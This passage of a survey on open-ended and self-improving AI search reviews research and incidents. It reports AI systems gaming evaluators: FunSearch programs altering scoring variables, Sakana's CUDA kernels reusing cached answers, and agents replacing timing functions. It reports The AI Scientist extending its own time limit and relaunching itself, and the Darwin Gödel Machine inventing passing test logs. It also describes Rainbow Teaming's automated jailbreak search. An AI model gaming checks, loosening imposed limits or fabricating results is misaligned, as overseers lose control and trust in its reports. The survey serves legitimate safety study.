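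Clune gave several reasons for publishing the idea anyway. New technology has done more good than harm, though Clune allowed that AI might be an exception. Society can prepare better for a risk it knows about. And if this is the fastest route to general AI, somebody will probably take it even if one researcher keeps it secret. The last reason supports warning people about the idea, but Clune also asked society to invest much more in it. Even if somebody would eventually build such a system, extra money could get it built sooner and leave less time for the safety research that Clune called essential.

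### Three levels of incentive

In 2020, Ecoffet, Clune and colleagues distinguished between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. They illustrated the distinction with biological evolution, imagining that someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | Meaning | In the evolution example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer wants, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence |
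| Explicit incentives | What the search actually selects for | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | What the agents themselves pursue | Food, sex and other desires |

A gap between the first two levels produces specification gaming. This happens in every kind of search, but Ecoffet and colleagues expect it to be harder to manage in open-ended search. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes that open-ended search will produce intelligence has to reward something else, such as survival in a rich world, and guess that intelligence will follow. The designer sets the rules but does not choose the results, much as an economic regulator does not choose which products are made.

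The agents' goals can also differ from what the search rewarded. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. The desire stayed the same when the environment changed. An AI could have the same problem if it is used in a different environment from the one it was trained in.

Much of AI safety research tries to close these gaps. Its standard illustration is an imaginary superintelligent AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because its goal is to make them. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of ability can be combined with any goal, however pointless.

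Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between behavior and the incentives that produced it can also be good. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans departed from the incentives that shaped them. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people now use it to question their inborn desires. They use birth control, and they value love, justice and creative work, much of which a society devoted only to reproduction would eliminate as inefficient.

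The weakness of this comparison is that humans are judging their own departure from evolution's incentives. Evolution produced them, and they approve of what they became. With AI, humans would be the designers, and an AI that abandoned its original incentives might approve of the result when people did not. Calling beneficial intelligence the "ideal objective" of evolution does not fix this, because evolution had no objective and the paper supplied one from human values.

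One possible answer is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if this view is correct, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgments as people. Philosophers dispute moral realism, though, and an agent might recognize a moral truth without caring about it.

The paper describes the wider problem as a tension between creativity and control, and compares two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and restricts what they tell one another, which slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know what balance between these extremes is best.

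### How repeatable is evolution?

A designer could control an open-ended search more easily if the same starting conditions usually led to similar results. To test whether they do, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a search for a fixed time and then splitting it into copies that continue with different random numbers. The further the copies drift apart, the less a designer can predict from their shared history.

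Biologists have run similar experiments on living things. The idea comes from Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying "life's tape" and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* contrasts this with the view of Simon Conway Morris, who thought evolution repeats itself because the problems living things face have a limited number of good solutions.

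The evidence partly supports both. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many experiments in which identical populations evolved separately under the same conditions. The populations often reached similar fitness, but they differed more in their traits and still more in the genetic changes behind those traits. Closely related populations were more likely to evolve the same solution than distantly related ones. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both extract grubs from dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers.

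In an experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations. The researchers replayed the experiment from earlier points and found that this ability depended on particular earlier mutations.

Biologists still disagree about how repeatable evolution is. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* favors repeatability, while *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* concludes the opposite for the proteins it examined. The protein study distinguishes chance, where any of several equally good results can occur, from contingency, where the result depends on earlier conditions and events. The distinction matters for control because someone who knew enough about those conditions could predict a contingent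 outcome.

Rare outcomes matter most for safety, and a few repeated runs can easily miss them. If a dangerous behavior appears in one run out of 12, as citrate use did, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is (11/12)^10, or about 42 percent. A researcher would need 35 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Large open-ended searches are expensive, so few laboratories could repeat one that often.

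Digital systems are easier to replay than bacteria because a computer can store their complete state. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) uses replays to look for earlier events that make a later result more likely. A designer who could recognize such events during a run would have some warning of the result.

People can sometimes steer evolution even when they cannot predict it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in each generation, while nobody could do that for the toads after their release.

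To measure how steerable a digital search is, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a second program to set the search's rewards. Researchers would give this program an exact statement of the goal, and it would learn which rewards lead the search there. This would not solve the harder problem of stating the goal exactly. They also call for automatic ways to interpret evolved agents, because existing methods often require manual work and suit particular kinds of neural network, while an open-ended search might produce kinds that nobody has studied.

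### A definition of open-endedness

This earlier work did not depend on an exact definition of open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one that does not require evolution in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Suppose the observer has seen the first t outputs and tries to predict a later one, output T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the size of the error, and let E stand for its average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, there is a still later output T′ with

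E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on. The system is learnable if, for all times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that seeing more of the earlier outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. Once a viewer has learned how static behaves, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television isn't novel. Someone keeps switching the second television between unrelated channels. It may keep surprising the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

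Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, to whom they are not new. It can also depend on time. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's agent AdA as open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities began to level off. They do not count a language model trained on a fixed dataset as open-ended, because an observer who could model the dataset would eventually have nothing left to learn.

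If people can no longer understand a system's outputs, they cannot supervise it. They also cannot learn from it, so under the paper's definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat human understanding as necessary for usefulness as well as safety, and add that the system should point out unexpected and important results to its users.

However, understanding something is not enough to make it safe. A series of increasingly effective poisons would be novel and learnable to a chemist, but the poisons would still be dangerous even though the chemist understood exactly why.

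### When a safety check expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the same definition to argue that open-ended AI needs its own safety research before anyone deploys it widely. In their view, a developer cannot establish safety once and for all, because the system keeps changing.

They begin with a measure of harm for each output. Write R(t, T) for the harm that an observer at time t expects from output T, and ε for the highest acceptable level. A check made at time t fails to cover the future if there are later times T < T′ with

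R(t, T) ≤ ε and R(t, T′) > ε

Suppose the limit is 1 on some scale of harm. If an observer expects a harm of 0.2 from next month's outputs and 3 from those a year away, approving next month's outputs does not show whether the later ones are acceptable.

The formula compares two estimates made at the same moment, so it describes only dangers that the observer already expects. Sheth and colleagues also worry about dangers that nobody foresees, such as a system for scientific discovery that unexpectedly finds a way to make a dangerous biological agent. In that case, the early estimate for the later output would be too low. A formula that covered such dangers would have to compare the estimate with what happens.

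There is some evidence that safety checks stop being valid as AI agents learn from their own activity. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models before and after they trained on data they had generated, and all of them became less safe. After this training, one agent no longer avoided clicking on phishing websites. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks, over as many as 800 steps.

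The cause of these failures is less certain. *SEABench* (2026) objects that the earlier comparison of agents before and after they changed did not trace particular failures to the changes, so some may have been due to chance or something else. It offers tests designed to separate these causes.

These agents also did not have to be open-ended in the formal sense. A system can become less safe whenever it changes, even if it never produces anything new. Sheth and colleagues describe how the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask for confirmation first, but lost that instruction when it shortened its stored record of the conversation. The user could not stop it remotely. The failure came from a long task and limited memory, not endless novelty.

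### From novelty to harm

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for losing alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Harm does not follow from those two properties alone either.

Imagine a program that writes an endless series of tunes. The first has one note, and each new tune repeats the previous one and adds a note chosen at random from 12 pitches. A listener who has heard the first t tunes knows the first t notes of tune T and has to guess the rest. The chance of guessing a note wrongly is 11/12, so the expected number of wrong notes is

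E[ℓ(t, T)] = (T − t) × 11/12

After ten tunes, the listener can expect about 9 wrong notes in tune 20 and 82.5 in tune 100. The program is novel because there is always a harder tune to come. It is also learnable, because after 50 tunes the listener can expect only about 46 wrong notes in tune 100. The program meets both conditions forever, yet every tune is harmless and every safety check stays valid. Clune had also used endless musical invention as an example, to illustrate an open-ended system that would never produce general AI.

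The argument needs two more premises to get from novelty to danger: that some of the outputs the system can reach are harmful, and that nothing reliably stops it from producing or using them. Both are plausible for an agent that writes software and has internet access, but neither is true of the tunes.

People can also know that a system is safe without being able to predict its behavior in detail. Ray did not foresee Tierra's parasites, but he had good reason to think that they could not spread outside Tierra. Safety depends on whether the limits on a system's effects hold, however strange its outputs become.

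### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues' strongest claim is that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this a structural feature of open-ended systems, but they do not derive it from their definitions or test it in an experiment.

Their main example is OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and its public library offered over 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that library. Growth seems to have outpaced security, but there is no slower-growing library for comparison, and the number of users measures popularity rather than novelty.

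The claim is false as a general law. The tune program could run ten times faster and choose from 24 pitches instead of 12, and its tunes would be more novel but still harmless. A badly designed system may also have room to improve in speed, novelty and safety at once.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose a team of people has to inspect every output and has 40 hours a week to do it. It can spend half an hour on each of 80 outputs, but only three minutes on each of 800. If the outputs are also less familiar, each one needs more time. Hiring more reviewers or automating some checks would ease the problem, so the trade-off depends on how much time and money checking takes.

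Ecoffet and colleagues had already suggested a way to measure that kind of tradeoff. Researchers would mark some of the Innovation Engine's picture categories as wanted and others as forbidden, then see whether the search could produce good pictures in the wanted categories without ever producing one in a forbidden category. In a simpler version, novelty search would look for as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. Comparing such runs with unrestricted ones would show how much the restriction reduces novelty or slows the search.

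*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* measures a related trade-off between safety and usefulness in agents that learn from experience. Giving the agents examples of refusing unsafe requests reduced their unsafe behavior but also made them refuse too often. This result is for one method, and a better method might reduce the trade-off.

Sheth and colleagues propose several ways to manage the risk. Designers could keep a search close to behavior known to be safe, limit how much each output may differ from the last, or build overseers that evolve along with the system. Staying close to known behavior gives up some of the novelty that makes open-ended search useful, and an evolving overseer would itself be a changing system that needs checking.

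### Cooperation, testing and the cost of caution

Some researchers are more optimistic and expect groups of open-ended agents to learn to cooperate on their own. Sheth and colleagues reply that agents that coordinate in a controlled experiment may not do so over long periods or in less restricted settings. Earlier experiments support this reply because they show that whether cooperation evolves, and whom it benefits, depends on the incentives. Mitri's robots helped or misled one another depending on what selection favored, and teammates in hide-and-seek worked together to trap the other team.

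There is better evidence that open-ended search can improve safety by finding the failures of other systems. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for requests that cause a language model to give unsafe answers. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten kinds of approach. One model altered stored requests, the target model answered the altered versions, and a third model judged which of two answers was less safe. The researchers compared answers instead of giving each a numerical score, partly because a search can exploit flaws in a score.

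After 2,000 rounds against a small version of Meta's Llama 2, about 92 percent of the requests in the archive produced an unsafe answer. A search that ignored the archive and started from scratch each time did worse, so building on earlier requests helped find better ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,200 such requests and tested it on 300 others. Its failure rate on these fell from 92 to 0.3 percent, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the requests it found still worked. The fixed test had overstated the model's safety because its requests came from searches against the old version. A search that adapts to the current model is a much harder test, and a developer can repeat it after every change.

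Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important benefit, but point out that the ability to discover new things can also produce less predictable failures. Rainbow Teaming's search has less freedom than an open-ended agent's. It produces text in a fixed set of categories for researchers to study, whereas an open-ended agent may act on what it finds.

Another objection is that safety rules could be ineffective, or so strict that they remove the benefits of open-ended search and delay useful science. Sheth and colleagues answer that they do not want to restrict development broadly, and that studying risks early may prevent harsher rules after an accident. This is milder than their opening statement that the risks must be addressed "before further development". They would tolerate more exploration in art and games, where mistakes do little harm, than in medicine, robotics and other fields where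 a failure could be severe or irreversible.

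## Language models that evolve programs and run research, 2022–2026

Tierra, Avida and GenProg all changed their programs at random, and most random changes break working code. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to make the changes instead. They trained it on edits that programmers had made to real software, so it could propose a plausible next version of a program. The evolved programs were short Python scripts that built walking robots in a simulator. As in earlier work, a MAP-Elites archive stored the best robot of each type.

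A language model helps most when an improvement needs several changes at once. Suppose a random mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a particular change. Three such changes then occur together about once in a billion attempts, and evolution can get there sooner only if the intermediate versions survive. A language model was trained on many programs in which such changes go together. The OpenAI researchers tested this by putting one to five bugs into a small program and counting how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as they added bugs, and random mutation never repaired all five. The language model's success rate fell much more slowly.

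Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about self-improving programs in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Earlier programs of this kind had to search through enormous numbers of low-level changes, and language models greatly reduce that search. Sakana AI reports that its program ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimization problems after trying only 150 candidates, while Lenski's Avida populations tried about 12 million programs each. The problems are too different for a fair comparison, but a search that needs so few candidates can test each one for hours.

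### Models that judge what is interesting

Novelty search can produce endless differences that nobody cares about. For example, an agent in a game could practice collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and each task would be new. In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed using a language model to filter out such tasks. Their method, OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), finds tasks on which the agent is making progress, then uses the language model to pick those that are interesting given what the agent can already do.

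OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, also generates the tasks. A language model writes code for a simulated world and for the test of success, and another model call compares the task with similar ones in an archive to decide whether to accept it. Code can describe almost any task, whereas POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. Sheth and colleagues explain that language models are useful here because they have learned a lot about human preferences from their training data.

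When a model judges candidates, a search can exploit its mistakes, as it can with any other score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. One involves ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The labels determined where each puzzle went in the archive. In one test, the first model began adding comments saying that its puzzles needed advanced skills, although the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labeling model repeated these claims, which made the archive look more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the code, without the comments.

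An early version of Rainbow Teaming had a similar problem. It used a classifier to score how unsafe each answer was, and the search found strange requests that led the classifier to mark safe answers as unsafe. Samvelyan's team then switched from scoring answers to comparing them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind used language models to evolve programs for mathematics and computing in FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve shares with OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source version:

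1. The system picks one or more stored programs as parents, usually ones with high scores.
2. It writes a prompt containing the parents' code, the problem and a request for an improvement.
3. The language model replies with a change to the code.
4. An automatic evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score for later rounds.

Both systems divide their programs into separate populations called islands, so that one early success does not take over the whole search. OpenEvolve's standard settings use five islands. After every 50 programs, each island copies its best 10 percent to its neighbors. OpenEvolve chooses a parent from the top fifth of an island 70 percent of the time and from the rest 30 percent of the time, so weaker programs can still lead to better ones.

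FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. The largest cap set in a three-by-three grid has four points, but finding the largest becomes very hard in grids with many dimensions. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program used the ranking to build a cap set.

People could read the resulting functions, unlike Thompson's evolved circuit. The researchers noticed that a high-scoring function treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric sets and quickly found much larger ones, which raised the problem's known lower bound by the most in 20 years. AlphaEvolve later extended the method from single functions to entire codebases and improved on matrix multiplication methods that had been the best known for more than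 50 years.

FunSearch also produced programs that gamed the evaluator. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs changed their own inputs or the evaluator's global variables. Others returned complex numbers to scoring code written for real numbers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a score subtracts the square of an error. Any real error lowers the score, but an error of 10i raises it by 100, because the square of 10i is −100.

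One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This closely resembles what the GenProg candidate did when it deleted the files of correct answers. Novikov thinks such problems are particularly likely when researchers ask a language model for code and judge the code by running it, but does not report how often they occurred.

### The AI Scientist

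In 2024 Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced The AI Scientist, which automates an entire machine-learning project. A person supplies working code for a research topic. A language model proposes ideas and searches for related papers, and a coding assistant changes the code and runs the experiments. The system then plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it.

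In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of several models tested, proposed 51 ideas on one of several topics and completed 25 papers for about $250, or $10 each. The papers were uneven in quality. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that the experiments for 5 of 12 ideas failed because of coding errors. One experiment that did run was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting throughout.

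The developers' paper also describes three incidents:

- The system wrote code that relaunched its own script, which caused "an uncontrolled increase in Python processes" until somebody intervened.
- It saved a copy of the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.
- When experiments ran too long, it sometimes "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" and did not try to make them faster. In an example that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, it changed the limit from two hours to four.

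The incidents had minor effects. The developers report no damage outside their own computers and write that such attempts are easy to spot and fix at current levels of ability. The storage problem looks like an ordinary programming mistake. In the 2026 account, the developers present the relaunch as a way to run for longer, but a simple mistake could also explain why the script called itself until it crashed.

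The change to the time limit is more worrying because it would have removed a restriction that the researchers had imposed. However, the limit was in code that the system could edit. A separate program that stopped each experiment after two hours would have kept working whatever the system wrote. In 2010, Schulte's team ran its evolved programs in a virtual machine, while the 2024 paper reports "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends much stricter isolation. The 2026 account says the code ran in "a controlled sandbox", which makes the original precautions sound stronger than they were.

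These incidents also differ from most earlier ones because they did not need generations of selection. A language model changed whatever prevented it from finishing an experiment. The same behavior could also be helpful. The developers had forgotten to create a folder for the results on one topic, and the model found and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper.

Some of The AI Scientist's scientific results were also misleading. Language models are usually scored on how well they predict the next piece of text, and a few of the system's designs improved this score by leaking information about the text they were supposed to predict. An early prompt told the system to always include additional comparison experiments. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The developers stopped this by telling it to report only results it had observed.

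In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by a second version of its research system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and the workshop accepted one, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*. The work appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Sakana AI now lists agents that "find shortcuts around the constraints they were given" among the failures it has seen repeatedly.

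### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that graphics chips run to do the calculations in AI. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translates an operation from PyTorch, a popular AI library, into a kernel and then evolves faster versions. Each prompt to the language models includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The system keeps successful kernels in an archive as stepping stones for other tasks.

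The researchers used KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks that tests whether a kernel gives the right answer and how quickly it runs. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times across all 250. The announcement emphasized much larger speedups, "as high as 10—100x" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025).

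Because Sakana had published the kernels, a Twitter user was able to examine them and found that the system was cheating the evaluation. By February 24, four days after the paper's date, Sakana had issued a statement. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

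*Kevin* (2025), which describes another project that trains a model to write kernels, explains one such flaw. The evaluator ran the original PyTorch code first, which left the correct answer in memory. The new kernel then received the same memory for its output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could therefore pass, because the rest was already there, and it would finish sooner than one that did all the work. The researchers fixed the flaw by running the new kernel first.

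Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then said the real improvement was closer to 10 to 100 percent, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is at most a doubling of speed, far below the advertised gains.

Sakana built a stricter benchmark and a new version of the system. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new version achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with known defects lowered the average to 1.49 times. The paper lists more than 80 of the 200 tasks as defective.

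A huge speedup can be misleading even when the kernel's answer is correct. One task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by another matrix. The PyTorch version used for comparison wasted time multiplying all the zeros. For a diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows, it did 1,000 multiplications for each number in the answer when one is enough. The new kernel was 51 times faster, but a sensible rewrite of the PyTorch code could also have avoided most of the waste. The original announcement included diagonal matrix multiplication among its highlights.

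The other kernel was 124 times faster. Its task included a step called softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The list in this task had only one number, so the result was always 1, and the kernel used that value without calculating it. This shortcut was valid for the task but would give wrong results on a longer list.

Researchers still have to screen Sakana's original kernels for gaming. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, it checked Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and moved on to the next fastest if that one failed.

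### How often programs game their tests

Ishibashi and colleagues built an evolutionary system called Vesper, in which a coding agent proposes each new program. The agent can open files, run the evaluator and correct its own errors. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human solution scores 2.634.

After each evaluation, a second agent inspected the program and removed it if it exploited the evaluator. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspecting agent removed an average of 26 out of 338 per run, about 8 percent. When the coding agent could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the inspecting agent removed an average of 92 out of 568, about 17 percent. When the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote the programs, the inspecting agent found no exploits with or without the database,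 though runs were shorter, averaging 87 and 101 programs respectively. The researchers concluded that more capable models produce more exploits.

That conclusion rests on one task, two models and two runs of each setup. The inspecting agent also used the cheaper model, so it was checking programs written by the same model and may have missed some exploits. But a simpler comparison supports the result. With the inspections turned off, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion, which is impossible for circles in such a small square, while the cheaper model's programs never scored above 2.636.

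Whether a model exploits an evaluator may depend as much on its access to the evaluator as on its ability. Ishibashi's team also used GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where it wrote about 1,500 programs per run but could not open files or run anything. None of those programs got an impossible score. In Vesper, the exploits did not ruin the search. After the researchers threw out the impossible scores, the best result without inspections was 2.63599, the same as with inspections.

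*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found a similar rate among agents that write kernels. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of roughly 4,060.

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did its work in a queue that the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
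| Saved correct answers during the correctness check and reused them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

These figures depend heavily on the test and on what counts as an exploit. Rounding numbers too coarsely is a much milder fault than replacing the clock. The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* were not necessarily evolutionary, and such exploits don't require evolution. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning, and it also learned to put work in a queue that the timer did not measure, which produced an entirely artificial 18-fold speedup.

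Other studies describe individual exploits without giving a rate. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) tried to evolve rules for what a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Some evolved programs kept everything, so the researchers made the evaluator check that each program kept exactly the permitted amount. A later program got a high score by changing code it was not supposed to edit, and the researchers discarded that result. The default prompt had asked for improvements without mentioning the markers that separated the editable code from the rest.

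### Whether understanding code leads to more exploits

Many of these loopholes are familiar from earlier digital evolution, but some would be very hard to reach by random changes. To replace a timing function, for example, a program has to refer to it by name. Kernels in *SOL-ExecBench* replaced one called "elapsed_time". There are about 10^17 strings of that length made from lowercase letters and underscores, and a partly correct name does nothing. GenProg could have used such a name only if it already appeared in the code it was rearranging. A language model trained on similar programs can write it on the first attempt.

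A case from the game NetHack also suggests that better-informed searches find new exploits. Researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to reward an agent that was supposed to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time by staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the test counted a success when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that the agent found it because the language model's guidance led it to explore more of the game, but they did not establish this.

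Other evidence weakens the claim. GenProg deleted its answer files without understanding what they were, and a program that keeps everything in memory is simple enough for random mutation to find. Human knowledge can also steer a system away from a loophole. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded it for making tools. The agent exploited a glitch that made items appear without being crafted. A version trained further on the opening minutes of human games, when players make basic tools properly, did not exploit the glitch.

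The newer systems also tend to have more access. Avida's organisms could use only a small artificial language, while a coding agent may be able to read the evaluator and edit the files around it. To separate the effect of understanding from the effect of access, researchers would have to test random mutation and a language model on the same task, with the same evaluator and permissions, and count the exploits each produces. The Vesper experiments come closest, but they compare two language models without including random mutation.

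## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2025–2026

A coding agent's access to files matters even more when those files include its own code. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, or scaffold, which is the ordinary software that writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. Most self-modifying agents edit the harness and leave the language model unchanged.

The idea of self-modifying programs is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could change its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

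### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed replacing that human judgment with mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

*2006* (2007) lists what such a machine starts with: axioms that describe its hardware and its own code, whatever its makers know about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for what it should maximize. One part of the program searches for pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof. The machine switches to the new program once it has proved that

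expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might still find, so Schmidhuber argues that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that is better only than similar changes.

The proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool sounds useful, but it may confuse the agent. Its effect depends on the language model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms from which to prove that effect in advance.

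*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of ever accepting a change that does not help. For example, a researcher who tolerates a 5 percent chance of such a mistake could allow 2.5 percent for the first test, 1.25 percent for the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 percent, but later changes need stronger evidence, so the system may reject more changes that would help.

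Proofs and tests don't protect against a badly chosen goal. If the utility function had a loophole, a Gödel machine could correctly prove that exploiting it was useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, gave up on proof and tested each change on programming tasks. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two simple tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

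1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
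5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, whose tasks are real problems from open-source software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

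The Polyglot result is for the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0 percent. A gap like this is common when a search picks the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks, because the winner's score is partly due to luck. The SWE-bench result may be slightly high for the same reason, since it comes from a subset used in the search.

Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. Agents gained tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text. They also began to try a task several times and use another language model call to choose the best attempt.

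Two comparisons tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in editing never carried over to later rounds. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, much as some lineages in Avida got worse before they evolved EQU.

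The improvements also carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, which would be hard to explain if it had only learned to exploit SWE-bench. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the starting agent's 20.0 percent.

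### Invented logs and missing markers

The paper's appendix and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describe two failures. In the first, when the record of an agent's earlier steps became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it produced a log of six passing tests, with a total running time of 0.001 seconds, and explained what each test had verified, though none of them had run. The false log became part of the agent's input, so in later steps the agent treated its code as tested.

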